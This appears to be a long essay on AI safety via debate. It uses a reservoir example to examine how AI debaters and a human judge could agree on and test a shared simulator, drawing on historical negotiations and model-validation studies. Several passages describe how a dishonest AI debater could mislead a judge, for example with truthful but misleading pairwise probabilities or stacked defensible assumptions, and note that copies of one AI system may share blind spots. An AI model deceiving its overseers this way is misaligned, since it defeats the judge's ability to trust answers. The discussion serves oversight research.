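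The same method would work for the reservoir. Here $x$ is one day's weather, $y$ is the next day's, and $z$ might be "rain comes in spells, and a wet day follows a wet day with probability 0.6". A person who reads $z$ can predict each day's weather from the day before without studying the whole record. Christiano's examples of what $z$ could contain are explicit forecasting models, background assumptions and estimates of important quantities, which is close to what the debaters need to agree on before they argue about consequences. He also wanted $z$ to express uncertainty, for instance by giving a range for a quantity instead of a single value, so the search need not end with one model that everybody has to treat as certain.

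A hypothesis about the whole world would be too long for anyone to read. Christiano imagines one the size of a library. Instead of reading it all, people could have two systems debate what to predict about $x$ if everything in the library were true, with each system citing the few passages that bear on the question. The systems could also debate how plausible the library is. The debates about prediction would have the same form as debates about an agreed simulator, since the parties in both take the model as given and argue only about what follows from it.

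Unlike an explicit simulator, imitative generalisation ends with a network that imitates people. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Christiano's post, pointed out a danger in this. Suppose the network learns from $N$ human answers and then answers $10N$ more questions. If it gives a catastrophic answer with probability $1/(10N)$, there is about a 90% chance that it gives none on the $N$ training questions, and about a 63% chance that it gives at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that his method controls only the average quality of the answers. An explicit simulator avoids this particular risk because the operator can run the program and debaters can check the run.

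### Where the regress ends

A critic commenting on UK AISI's online version of the safety case sketch remarked that in some extreme theoretical limit "anything is deductively verifiable (except the prior)". The critic was referring to Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every hypothesis a computer could run and favours the simple ones. Two debaters could in principle argue about each step of that calculation, but they could not deduce the prior it starts from. The critic also did not think real systems could carry out such a debate.

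In imitative generalisation, debates about the plausibility of $z$ can break it down into smaller and smaller claims, but, as *Notes on Learning the Prior* explains, they must stop at statements simple enough for a human to judge. So the regress ends in human opinion, and Buhl and colleagues rest their safety case on the same assumption of good human input. But here people judge questions such as whether rain tends to come in spells, on which ordinary human judgement is worth something. It is worth much less on whether the dam will overflow if we keep the gates shut.

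A judge who is reliable on short statements may be unable to judge a large model made of them. If a simulator rests on 1,000 independent statements, each 99% likely to be true, the probability that they are all true is about 1 in 23,000, even though the judge would accept every one. In practice the statements would not be independent, so the judge would also have to work out how they depend on one another.

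Checking a few claims at a time isn't enough for that. *Notes on Learning the Prior* illustrates this with a four-sided die. Suppose three claims about a roll are "it is 1 or 2", "it is 1 or 3" and "it is 1 or 4". Any two are true together with probability 1/4, and so are all three, since a roll of 1 makes them all true. Now replace the last claim with "it is 2 or 3". Any two are still true together with probability 1/4, but all three can't be. A dishonest debater could truthfully report the probability of every pair and still persuade the judge that an impossible combination has a 1/4 chance.

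*Notes on Learning the Prior* uses an example from Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of both the 2018 debate paper and the safety case sketch, to argue that a statement in a large model may depend on more than a few others. A language model can write a long series of sentences that starts with a description of a husky and ends with the colour of ripe tomatoes, changing very little at each step. Every sentence is closely related to many neighbours, and there is no obvious place to divide the series into separate topics. Irving hoped that researchers could find out exactly when judgements about small groups of statements mislead, and then either rule out arguments that exploit those cases or show that a short rebuttal always exists, but whether they can is still a research question.

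The judge can partly avoid this problem when choosing between two models. If the parties agree on 999 of the 1,000 statements, the judge only needs to ask how plausible each version of the remaining statement is, given the others, because the shared part cancels when we divide one prior by the other. The two reservoir engineers, for example, agree on the level, the dam, the effect of a wet day and the share of wet days, and differ only about whether rain comes in spells. This is a good argument for agreeing on as much as possible before arguing about the rest. But the agreed part can still be wrong, and the comparison will not reveal it. If a wet day actually raises the level by 3, an overflow still takes two wet days and neither verdict changes, but if it raises the level by 4, one wet day is enough and both engineers have seriously underestimated the risk.

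People may also be unable to read the best hypothesis. Barnes doubts that text can efficiently express everything a network learns about images, and is even less sure how to help a person understand instructions about how proteins fold. She suggests instead that $z$ be a neural network with notes on what its parts do, such as "this neuron indicates the presence of dog ears". The notes could be wrong without making the network fit the training photos any worse. If somebody labels a snow detector "husky detector", the only protection is for people to notice that ears and fur don't affect the detector.

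Christiano also became more doubtful. In a later comment, he expected that $z$ would need to be about as large as the network it was meant to replace, and admitted that the approach might be "just a reframing of the original problem". Barnes said in an interview with Filan (2021), quoted in *Notes on Learning the Prior*, that researchers had nothing in mind that seemed likely to work, although she thought the direction was right.

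Agreeing on a model of one reservoir is a modest goal compared with these ambitions. It requires a readable hypothesis about a narrow subject, and hydrologists have long written such hypotheses. But the agreed model leaves out whatever an AI system has learned but can't express in a form the other parties can assess. The operator may then get a forecast that people can examine but that is worse than the one the AI system could have given.

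### Who supplies the program

The *Topological Debate Framework* faces the same regress. It lets debaters choose the settings of a simulation, which presupposes that somebody has a simulation. After a commenter described several ways a simulator could mislead, the framework's author identified the most serious problem as the possibility that the software might never converge to the truth. In the author's view, this exposes one of the main weaknesses of debate, the difficulty of grounding it in reality. Designers who want a debate to reward the truth must first give it some definition of a true answer. The author conceded that requiring users to bring their own simulator only postpones that problem.

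The author next suggested that users might not need to write the program, as long as they could recognise a valid one. Suppose that two debaters disagree about whether the wings of a new aeroplane will snap. One submits a 50,000-line simulator with a hidden bug that makes the wings look weaker than they are. The other answers with 200,000 lines that fix the bug, many of them a formal proof that it is gone. The first debater may then reply to the proof. If a program behaves absurdly in some extreme case, an honest debater can show that case to the users, who can see that something is wrong without understanding the code.

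This is a real improvement if finding an absurd case is much easier than writing a good simulator. It probably is for the reservoir, where anyone can see that a program is wrong if the water level rises on a dry day with the gates open. But neither of the rain models is absurd. A user who looked at a few weeks of simulated weather from each might find both natural, and would have to go back to the records to choose between them. The author recognised that comparing programs could itself become a hard computational problem, and said that the new suggestion also postponed the difficulty.

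### Debating the limits of a theory

Sometimes the parties know that every available model is wrong. Irving and Wei Dai, who writes about philosophy and AI, discussed this case at length in the comments on the safety case sketch. Dai first worried that a debate between powerful systems might present the judges, whether people or models of people, with questions unlike any that humans have considered before. People deal with such questions by doing philosophy, which is slow and may be hard for AI systems to learn.

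Irving broadly agreed, and proposed a way to reduce the load on the judges. Debate speeds up an otherwise infeasible computation by building it from manageable parts, which can be ordinary software as well as human judgements. Researchers who understand a subject fairly well can therefore formalise some of it. They would check a formal description against human judgements on familiar questions, then rely on it so that the next stage needs fewer human judgements, and repeat the process.

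In the reservoir example, each step would leave people a smaller question than the one before. They would first check the daily bookkeeping of the water, which is familiar and easy. Once that was in a program, they would no longer have to guess how high the water would be after two wet days, and could concentrate on the rain. After using the records to work out how often wet days follow one another, they would add that to the program too.

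Dai did not think this would work for philosophy, because formal solutions to philosophical problems have often looked right at first and turned out to be flawed. He gave decision theory and Solomonoff induction as examples. Irving replied that both have held up the way Newtonian physics has. Newton's theory is wrong, but it gives good answers over a very wide range of conditions.

Dai asked whether that was good enough to build into an AI system. He argued that people can see that the philosophical theories fail on some questions, but can't formally describe where the theories are right. He asked Irving to imagine an AI system trained by debate that used Newtonian physics to answer every physics question. Dai said the result would be "pretty disastrous", especially if the system had adversaries.

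Irving answered by considering a general case in which people have theory A and AI systems have discovered a better theory B that no debate can explain to the judge. People still know something about the range over which they have tested theory A, such as the energies and distances. It should therefore be easier for a debater to show that a question falls outside that range than to establish theory B. The judge can then decline to use theory A to answer it. Irving noted that physicists saw the limits of Newtonian physics long before they had relativity or quantum theory to replace it.

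Suppose that theory A, the independent model, is used at the reservoir, and that engineers have tested it only against the total number of wet days in each season. It passes, because 20% of days are wet. To object to using it for a three-day plan, a debater only has to show that nobody has checked the model against runs of consecutive wet days, and that the risk depends on them. It doesn't have to prove that rain comes in spells or say what $q$ is. The judge can confirm both points from the test reports and the list of sequences that lead to an overflow. A model's domain of validity is the range of conditions in which it has been tested and found accurate enough, and a dispute about that domain is often easier to settle than one about the truth.

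This also answers part of Dai's complaint about Newtonian physics. His imagined system is dangerous because it uses Newton's theory for every question about physics. A system that refused to use the theory for particles near the speed of light would be safer but less useful. Dai's point about adversaries still holds, though, because somebody who wants a model to fail will look for conditions that its testers never thought to vary. A list of tested energies and distances doesn't protect against a failure that depends on something else. An honest debater has to notice the missing condition and convince the judge that it matters.

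Irving acknowledged the drawback, which he called a capability cap. The AI systems know theory B, but people cannot use it, so some questions go unanswered. That is tolerable only if people aren't harmed by lacking theory B. If several AI systems were competing and only the best theory could win, the cautious side would lose. Irving thought there was a reasonable chance of avoiding the worst case, but he was not at all confident. Dai replied that he found decision theory much more confusing than Irving's account suggested.

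Another participant objected that the two were treating different kinds of question alike. Some questions have a true answer that takes a lot of work to find, while others, including ethical ones, have no answer apart from what people decide after reflection. Irving's argument about tested ranges helps with the first kind, such as whether the dam will overflow, but not with the second, such as how many shortages are as bad as one flood.

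The physics analogy fits reservoirs better than it fits philosophy, because rivers have gauges and engineers can write down which levels and seasons they have tested a model for. But the rain may come before anyone has built a better model. If the judge finds that a three-day plan lies outside every model's tested range, the operator still has to either open the gates or keep them shut.

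## What happened when negotiators agreed on a model

Governments and water users have several times accepted a common computer model during a dispute and then negotiated over its results. Their experience is the closest thing to evidence on whether parties with opposing interests can agree on a model, and what they then argue about.

### Payments for mining the seabed

In the 1970s, delegates to the United Nations conference on the Law of the Sea were writing rules for mining manganese nodules, lumps of ore on the deep-ocean floor that also contain nickel, copper and cobalt. A new International Seabed Authority would oversee the mining, and companies would pay it for the right to mine. Nobody had run such a mine commercially, so delegates had no accounts to consult when they disagreed about how much a company could afford to pay.

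A group at MIT led by Professor J. D. Nyhart had built a financial model of a mine that would collect three million tons of nodules a year. For example, a user could enter a new water depth, and the program would work out the pumping power, the pipe size and the ship, then the costs, and finally the return to investors (Doelling, 1978, *Deep Ocean Mineral Mining*). Users could change nearly all of the model's almost 200 input variables. The group had developed more than three quarters of its cost estimates independently of the four industry consortia. The consortia reviewed earlier drafts, but so did banks, other technical schools and two US government agencies.

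The model's main output was the internal rate of return, which is the discount rate at which a project's income, converted into today's money, equals its costs. Doelling reports how this rate changed when the group altered one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Internal rate of return |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.14% |
| No borrowing (the baseline assumes half the money is debt) | 15.41% |
| Two-year delay between investing and mining | 12.95% |
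| Nickel price 25% lower | 12.78% |
| Total revenue 25% lower | 9.51% |

James Sebenius, who had first-hand experience of the talks, studied this case and three others in *The Computer as Mediator* (1981). He argues that a model can do some of a mediator's work if it appears independent and credible. Negotiators learn from it, use it as a shared basis for testing proposals, and find terms that benefit both sides. They can also give up an entrenched position because of the model's results, which is easier than conceding to an opponent.

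A financial model can help delegates find payment schedules that benefit both sides, which they would miss if they argued only about the size of the payment. Suppose a company discounts future money at 18% a year and the Authority at 5%. The company would rather pay $30 million in ten years than $10 million now, because the later payment costs it $5.7 million in today's money. The Authority also prefers the later payment, which is worth $18.4 million today at its own discount rate.

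But the model could not determine what return a company ought to earn. The baseline mine was worth $349 million at a discount rate of 8%, but lost $24 million at 20%. Two delegates could therefore agree on all the engineering and still disagree about whether the companies were getting a bargain.

The delegates reached what the publisher of Sebenius (1984), *Negotiating the Law of the Sea*, calls a sophisticated agreement on the financial side of ocean mining. The United States then rejected the treaty. The Reagan administration had paused negotiations in 1981 while it reviewed the American position, and its ambassador, James Malone, said the mining provisions "would deter the development of deep seabed mineral resources" (Multinational Monitor, 1982). According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Law of the Sea Treaty* (1982), which criticized the treaty, 130 countries supported the draft in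 April 1982, 17 abstained, and Venezuela, Turkey and Israel joined the United States in rejecting it.

Malone's government objected to the whole system of rules, including an Authority with its own mining company. Payments were only one part of that system, though his claim sounds like one that a financial model could test. Sebenius had warned in 1981 that models may be irrelevant where negotiators' basic values or ideologies clash.

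The Authority has since gone back to MIT for a new model, which Kirchain, Roth and colleagues (2019) describe in their *Report to the International Seabed Authority*. Participants at one workshop were supposed to compare the costs of the main ways of processing the ore. They instead discussed the many possible processes and how the model should treat them, and reached only some consensus (MIT, 2022). Delegates were still working on draft regulations for commercial mining in July 2026, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026*. No mine has opened under the rules that the 1978 model informed, so nobody knows whether its 18.14% figure was roughly right.

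### Acid rain in Europe

In 1985, 21 countries signed a protocol committing each to cut its sulphur emissions, or the sulphur it sent across its borders, by at least 30%. They negotiated it without an integrated model. A flat percentage is simple, but it doesn't account for differences in how much cuts cost each country or how much damage the emissions do.

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria built a model called RAINS that takes both into account. Users set a target for how much acid may fall in each area, and the model finds the cheapest emission cuts that meet it.

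Suppose, for example, that countries A and B each emit 100,000 tonnes of sulphur a year and do equal harm to the same lakes. A can remove a tonne for $200, and B for $800. If both cut 30%, they remove 60,000 tonnes for $30 million, of which A pays $6 million. If A makes the whole cut, the lakes get the same protection for $12 million. But A's bill has doubled, so the countries now have to negotiate over who should pay it.

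Negotiators adopted cost-effectiveness as a guiding rationale for the second sulphur protocol, signed in Oslo in 1994. IIASA's *The RAINS Model* describes this as the first time a computer model had been at the centre of negotiations for a major environmental agreement. In IIASA's account, the model let negotiators concentrate on finding the best environmental protection at the lowest cost instead of getting sidetracked in scientific details. IIASA also claims that negotiators could not have reached a later agreement covering several pollutants without a model like RAINS.

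That last claim is hard to assess, because nobody can rerun the negotiations without the model. *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe* points out that in 1985 countries agreed on a first step on acid rain and on the convention to protect the ozone layer without using a model, though those agreements may have been easier to reach. The same paper says that whether negotiators accept a model depends on many factors, and that attitudes to using models for acid rain differed between Europe and North America, so having a good model was not enough to make negotiators want to use it.

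Negotiators accepted the model even though its errors were not fully understood. *From Economic Activities to Critical Load Exceedances in Europe*, by Suutari, Amann and colleagues, analysed the uncertainty in two RAINS scenarios after negotiators had already relied on such models.

### Building the model together

Delegates in the two international cases used models that other people had built. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which manages many American rivers and dams, has used a different method since the early 1990s. In this method, called shared vision planning, the people in a water dispute help build the model. It grew out of the Corps' National Drought Study. Washington State University describes the modeller's role as neutral, like a facilitator's. Water users, officials and scientists work on the model together and learn the technical side of the problem as they go.

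The Corps' Institute for Water Resources says the process can give the parties a common understanding of the river and help them agree on a plan that serves several interests. If it works as intended, they stop disputing how much water there is and where it goes, and argue instead about how to share it.

There is little evidence that collaborative modeling works. *Does Collaborative Modeling Lead to Better Management of Our Water Resources?* (2009) notes that advocates call the method "cheaper, better, and faster" than the alternatives and asks whether anyone can prove this. The Institute and a contractor, SRA International, developed performance measures to try to find out, well over a decade after the Corps began using the method.

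Planners also applied the method to the river basins that Alabama, Florida and Georgia share. Florida later sued Georgia over water from one of them, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case in 2021. Although joint modelling did not prevent the lawsuit, it may have narrowed the states' disagreement. To tell, we would need to know how the dispute would have gone without it.

### An accepted model that was wrong

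Agreeing on a model does not protect the parties if the model is wrong, as Canada's northern cod shows. People had fished this stock off Newfoundland and Labrador for some four centuries. In the 1980s, scientists at the federal Department of Fisheries and Oceans estimated its size. The government adopted their estimates as its official basis for setting catch limits, but the fishers had not negotiated over them.

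Sustainable Fisheries UW interviewed Jake Rice, who joined the department in 1982 to study the cod and later became its chief scientist. He says the first warnings came in the 1985 and 1986 assessments. The offshore fleet's catches were rising sharply, while inshore fishers were having some of their worst summers in a generation. The scientists couldn't explain the difference, and the matter became political. A review team examined it, and the minister later commissioned a second panel. That panel's report, Harris (1990), *Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock*, came out that February. By then, Rice says, the scientists were more certain that the stock was declining. The government closed the fishery in 1992.

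Others had been confident that the cod stock had not collapsed. U.S. GLOBEC's *Northern Cod* reports that the stock's estimated size fell sharply between 1987 and 1989, but calls the public's belief that the stock itself had collapsed "erroneous".

*Lessons for Stock Assessment from the Northern Cod Collapse* (Walters and Maguire, 1996) describes two ways assessment errors can lead to overfishing. Optimistic long-term forecasts encourage people to build too many boats, and optimistic estimates of the current stock lead the government to set catch limits too high.

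One popular explanation for the overestimates is that the scientists relied too much on commercial catch rates. Suppose a stock has fallen from 1,000 to 500 units, but the remaining fish gather in dense shoals that boats can easily find, so the catch per hour falls by only 10%. A model that treats the catch rate as proportional to the stock will estimate the stock at 900. If the rule is to catch a fifth of the stock, the limit will be 180, which is 36% of the actual stock.

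This explanation may not be right. *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse* tests it against the historical data and argues that researchers have not validated all the supposed lessons of the cod collapse. Surveys also found that offshore cod kept declining after the fishery closed, which overfishing alone does not easily explain. Whatever the cause, the government kept allowing fishing for about six years after the first signs of trouble.

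Part of the problem may have been that the scientists who estimated the cod stock worked for the department that managed the fishery, and the department had political reasons to prefer some estimates to others. *Is scientific inquiry incompatible with government information control?* documents non-scientific influences on what the department told the public about cod.

### Conditions for agreement

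In the cases where parties accepted a model, someone outside the immediate dispute usually built it or ran the modelling. MIT and IIASA were not parties to the treaties, and shared vision planning relies on a neutral modeller. In Nyhart (1985), *Coastal Zone and Continental Shelf Conflict Resolution*, a mediator describes a similar concern for neutrality in a dispute over oil drilling and fishing on Georges Bank, off New England. He held a meeting of the opposing groups at the University of Rhode Island, partly because its scientists were widely respected and partly because the state, unlike Massachusetts, had not joined the lawsuit. Neutrality mostly makes a model easier to accept and doesn't ensure that it is accurate.

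Participants could also inspect or change what went into the models. This is clearest for the MIT model, which had a long list of adjustable inputs, and for shared vision planning, in which the parties help write the model. Governments officially reviewed some of the RAINS emissions data in 1996, but that was after the Oslo agreement.

These cases don't support a third condition that seems sensible in theory, that the parties should accept the model before they know whom it will favour. MIT's 1978 brief gave the baseline return alongside the description of the model, so any delegate who read it could see the result before deciding whether to trust the method. Countries and water users also know their interests long before a modeller arrives.

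Samarasan (1990), in *Negotiation as Discovery and Design*, gives a different list, which he presents as ideal conditions. All parties should accept the use of models, understand the models at some level, and feel that they own the process. Otherwise, he warns, a model adds something else to fight about or "subtly shifts the locus of a conflict without helping to resolve it". This is the regress objection in a negotiator's terms. He also notes that no widely adopted way of resolving disputes explicitly used computers at the time.

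This evidence comes from a few cases, mostly described by people with a stake in the method. Lance Antrim, who co-authored the original MIT model with Nyhart, recounts its use in the Law of the Sea talks in a volume Nyhart edited. IIASA promotes RAINS. The Corps published Bourget's *Converging Waters* (2011), a book on collaborative modelling for water decisions. People are also more likely to write up a negotiation that succeeded than one in which the delegates ignored the model. None of these accounts includes a comparison with similar disputes that had no model, so they show that negotiators can agree on a model but not how often they do or how much it helps.

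### From negotiators to AI debaters

Sebenius describes the benefit of changing position without conceding, which has no obvious counterpart in AI debate because debaters have no voters at home to face. Debaters can still use an agreed model as common ground for testing proposals. Instead of trading rival forecasts about the reservoir, they can run the same program with the gates open and with the gates shut.

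The gap in expertise is more worrying. Samarasan writes that when governments use models in complex talks, technical experts from each side normally discuss the models among themselves and then advise the policy-makers. At best, the policy-makers take the results at face value, and at worst they ignore any results that don't support what they already wanted. He adds that technicians are no better than policy-makers at ignoring their self-interest. In AI debate, the debaters are like the technicians and the judge is like the policy-maker, but the gap in expertise may be much wider.

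Adjustable inputs are then a risk as well as a safeguard. A debater who wanted to show that seabed mining was unprofitable could assume a lower nickel price, a two-year delay and no borrowing. Each assumption is defensible by itself, but together they would cut the return in the MIT baseline from 18% to about 5%, assuming their effects simply add up, which is only roughly true. A judge who doesn't know which of the 200 inputs matter might accept each change.

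Samarasan's remedy is to give negotiators a simple model they can understand, linked to a more detailed one. They look for solutions in the simple model, then check them in the detailed one. A judge could do the same with the reservoir plan, varying the chance that one wet day follows another to see when the plan fails. The judge would still depend on someone to show that the simple model matches the detailed one.

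The opposing debater is another safeguard, because it has the same expertise and can object to a misleading assumption. How hard it will look for one depends on when the debaters learn their sides. AI developers can easily fix the model first and then assign the sides at random, which is nearly impossible with nations. Neither debater can then gain by biasing the model toward its own side, but neither has much reason to look for faults in it either. When a mining country and a country hoping for mining revenue both accept a model, that is some evidence that the model is fair, because each would lose if it were biased against them. Acceptance by two debaters with nothing yet at stake is weaker evidence. If they are copies of the same AI system, they may also miss the same faults, or share a preference about what people do with the result. Developers would therefore need to reward them separately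 for finding faults in the model.

People still need to look for faults in a model after everyone has accepted it. Suppose the parties at the reservoir have agreed to treat each day's weather as independent, and the debate returns a 10.4% risk of overflow. One debater knows of records showing that rain in the valley comes in spells, but can't win by mentioning them if the judge may consider only what follows from the agreed model. The records are then like the inshore fishers' bad summers, which were evidence about the cod from outside the official estimates. When parties agree on a model, they also have to agree on a way to reopen it and on what evidence would be enough to do so.

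## Testing the chosen model against the world

The parties at the reservoir could agree to treat wet days as independent even if rain in the valley comes in spells. Their agreement is not evidence that the model is right, so they also have to test it.

### Seasons kept out of the fitting

Engineers can adjust a model until it matches a set of records, so the match proves little. They therefore keep some records back for testing. Suppose they fit both rain models to ten old wet seasons and reserve three more, a total of 360 days. Both models predict about 72 wet days in the reserved seasons. The model with independent wet days predicts that about 14 of those will be followed by another wet day, while the model with rainy spells predicts about 43. Under the independent model, the standard deviation of this count is about 3.4, so a count near 43 would rule that model out.

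The operator cares more about how often at least two days out of three are wet. The engineers could split the 360 days into 120 blocks of three and count the blocks with at least two wet days. They should find about 12 such blocks if wet days are independent and 21 if rain comes in spells. That gap is only 2.6 standard deviations, compared with 8.5 for the count of wet days that follow wet days, so the disputed assumption is easier to test with the same records than the final answer is.

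A model can closely match the records and still have a serious fault. In *HydroTuring*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted two simple river models to the same record of daily runoff. One conserved water, and the other sent 15% of its incoming water to a sink that did not appear in its outputs. The first model scored 0.97 and the second 0.93 on a standard hydrological measure, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always predicting the average flow. A widely cited guideline rates anything above 0.75 as very good.

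HydroTuring is a benchmark designed to find such faults without any river records. Many of its tests run a model twice, change one input, and compare the results with what physics requires. For instance, if the air is warmer and the rain is the same, runoff must fall, and a storm added on one day can't affect the days before it. The benchmark has 37 tests, and its developers applied them to 32 models. Of the 28 models with at least five scores, the only ones that passed everything were three reference models that the developers knew to be physically exact. Models built from physical processes passed 76% of their scored tests and AI models passed 74%, so neither kind should be trusted by default. A neural network for forecasting floods failed 6 of the 11 tests that applied to it.

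Almost half of the model-test pairs had no score, because the models did not output the quantities required for the tests. The parties to a debate should therefore insist on a simulator that reports every store and flow of water, because otherwise nobody can check where the water went.

### Good predictions from the wrong mechanism

The operator needs to know what a release would do, but a model can predict the usual course of events very well without containing that information. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with planets in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They used Newton's laws to simulate ten million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict each planet's next position. In solar systems it had not seen, the network's predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

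The researchers then trained the network further on a different quantity, the gravitational force on each planet. If it had learned Newton's laws from the orbits, this should have been easy, but its force predictions were poor. To find out what rule the predictions followed, the researchers searched for the formula that best described them in each of five samples of solar systems. The true force depends on the two masses and the distance between them. The search produced a different formula for each sample, and three of the five left out distance. A comparison model trained on the true masses, positions and velocities gave the correct law every time.

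*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network started with no information about which bins were adjacent. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates, added noise during training, and gave the network only the most recent positions. It then learned an internal representation of the forces. When they gave it a longer history, it fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had done. A learned simulator can therefore acquire the right mechanism. But the researchers could recognise that mechanism because they already knew Newton's law, and nobody has an equivalent law for a whole river valley.

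A similar network trained on the reservoir's gauge readings might predict tomorrow's level accurately as long as the operators followed their usual practice. If they had always opened the gates before a storm, that accuracy would be no evidence that the network could predict the level in a storm with the gates shut. The engineers could test part of this by releasing a little water on randomly chosen calm days and comparing the drop in level with the model's prediction. This would show whether the model correctly predicts the effect of small releases, but not of large ones.

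The parties could also use a language model as the simulator. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a 2024 test in which language models predicted the next state of a text game. Even strong models had only modest accuracy on non-trivial steps, especially those involving arithmetic or changes the player had not caused. Language models have improved a lot since then, so this result may be out of date. *World Models* (2026), another survey, reports that language models' errors also compound over long runs.

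It is probably safer to have the language model write a program that engineers can read and run. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) proposes several checks on such programs, including whether they run, whether they contain unreachable states, and how they compare with a trusted reference model if one exists. According to the paper, without a reference, analyzing a program's structure cannot establish that the program is wrong. Programs A and B, which differed only in the season's inflow, would look equally good in such an analysis.

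### Forecasts registered in advance

Held-out records become less useful the more often people test against them. Suppose the engineers try 20 worthless models, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 64%.

The records may also contain information that the forecaster should not have had. Weather researchers often use reanalyses, reconstructions of past weather from many sources. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that these may include data that were not available when a real forecast would have been due. AI weather models also learn from reanalyses, so using the same data to compare them with physics-based models gives them an unfair advantage. AI debaters make this problem worse because they may have seen the valley's rainfall during training, even if the engineers locked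 away three seasons of records.

Forecasts of future events avoid both problems. The parties can give the judge each model's forecasts for the coming season, and the rule for scoring them, before the season starts, when nobody can tune a model to its rainfall. If the engineers had chosen the independent model because it happened to fit the reserved seasons, it would probably score worse on a new one.

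But an operator who has to decide by Friday cannot wait for a season to end. The season also tests the model only on the weather it brings. If it never rains for more than two days in a row, accurate forecasts are little evidence of how well the model would predict the effects of a week of rain.

### Storms stronger than any in the records

The valley's records may contain no flood like the one that would destroy the dam. Events that are physically possible but so rare that the records contain no example are called gray swans. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* by removing strong storms from an AI model's training data.

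The researchers used FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead and repeats the step to make longer forecasts. They prepared five versions of its training data, which covered 1979 to 2015, and trained five networks on each. The 25 networks then forecast Category 5 cyclones, the strongest class, from 2018 to 2023. The researchers measured strength by the air pressure at a cyclone's centre, which is lower in stronger storms, and Category 5 in these data meant a pressure below 970 hectopascals (hPa).

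| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| Everything | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| A quarter removed at random, with strong cyclones kept | About the same |
| Category 3–5 tropical cyclones removed everywhere (also a quarter of the data) | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa, and storms that were already strong weakened |
| Strong cyclones removed from one ocean basin only | Much better in that basin than with strong cyclones removed everywhere |

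Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 miles per hour in one day in 2023. The networks trained without strong tropical cyclones predicted a moderate Category 3 storm, and nothing in their output indicated that the forecast was unreliable. Yet their average scores for global weather were about as good as those of the networks trained on all the data.

The engineers could run an easier version of this experiment by fitting their model without the three wettest seasons and then checking whether it predicts them. If it failed, they would know not to use it for floods larger than those in the records. If it succeeded, they would have some reason to trust it for floods slightly larger than those of the wettest season, though not for one several times as large.

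Sun and colleagues tested only one network design and one type of extreme weather, and newer AI models have done better in other comparisons. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found that AI models that produce a range of possible forecasts predicted record-breaking heat better than the physics-based system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts in every region studied. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that one AI model predicted the positions of about 90% of 41 cyclones in 2025 better than the European system did, although the model underestimated the strongest winds.

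This is consistent with the experiment with FourCastNet. A heatwave can break the record in one town and still resemble heatwaves elsewhere in the training data, just as FourCastNet could learn about strong tropical cyclones in one ocean from those in another. The networks that failed had no strong tropical cyclones anywhere in their training data.

The choice of score can also decide which model wins. Biegert and colleagues compared three AI weather models with a physics-based one on heat, cold and wind records in 2022. When they scored the models only on records that occurred, the physics-based model generally won. When they also counted false alarms, the AI models often did better. For every 100 heat records that occurred, the physics-based model predicted 53 and raised 99 false alarms, while an AI model called Aurora predicted 27 and raised 11. On these counts, the physics-based model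 is the better choice if a missed record is more than about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm.

A score that ignores false alarms also rewards a forecaster for predicting disaster every day. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. The parties at the reservoir should therefore choose the score before they run the test, which means deciding again how many needless releases are as bad as one flood.

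Another option is to create extreme events artificially. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, made small changes to the weather at the start of a simulation of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They searched for changes that would make it turn west like Hurricane Sandy, and found a version with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. The reservoir engineers could feed such storms into their program. But the storms come from another model, so the exercise can show that the two models disagree but not which is right. Physical laws provide a firmer test, because a program that loses water is wrong no matter how rare the storm is.

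### A domain of validity that a judge can apply

After these tests, the engineers can list the conditions in which the model was accurate enough. The list is only useful in a debate if the judge can apply it to a new plan without repeating the tests. For the reservoir, it might look like this.

| Condition | Range in which the model passed |
|---|---|
| Level at the start | 3 to 8 |
| Length of the plan | Up to 5 days |
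| Wet days in a row | Up to 4 |
| Early release | Up to 2 units |

A debater who relies on the model has to show that the plan stays within every range. The three-day plan with the gates shut does, but a plan to release 4 units today does not, and the opponent only has to point to the last row to show this. The judge should then treat the model's answer as untested rather than false. Sun and colleagues likewise place the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a model can extrapolate to unseen extremes.

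*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes an automatic version. In the paper's example, a delivery robot has learned its way around a warehouse mostly from the main corridor. It finds a shortcut, and its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the model has no data on the forklifts that drive there. A verifier would mark the shortcut as uncertified until the robot had collected more data. The proposal is a research agenda, and no one has shown that such a system works.

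A list of separate ranges can lead a judge to trust a model too much or too little. The FourCastNet networks that failed had been trained on plenty of pressures below 988 hPa, but only in cyclones outside the tropics, which form and strengthen differently, so a judge who checked only the pressure range would have trusted them. Insisting on data from the same ocean would have meant rejecting other networks that had learned something useful from similar storms elsewhere. The engineers should therefore also describe the mechanism they tested. For instance, the range "up to 4 wet days" might be valid for steady winter rain but not for thunderstorms that drop the same amount of water in an hour.

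Testing every combination of conditions is impossible. The HydroTuring paper (Li and colleagues) considers dividing six quantities, such as temperature and soil moisture, into ten ranges each. That makes a million combinations, and 40 years of daily records can cover at most 1.5% of them. Almost every new plan will involve some untested combinations, and the judge has to decide which of them matter. The debaters can help by arguing about causes, but then the judge is relying on the debaters' theory of the valley as well as on the tests.

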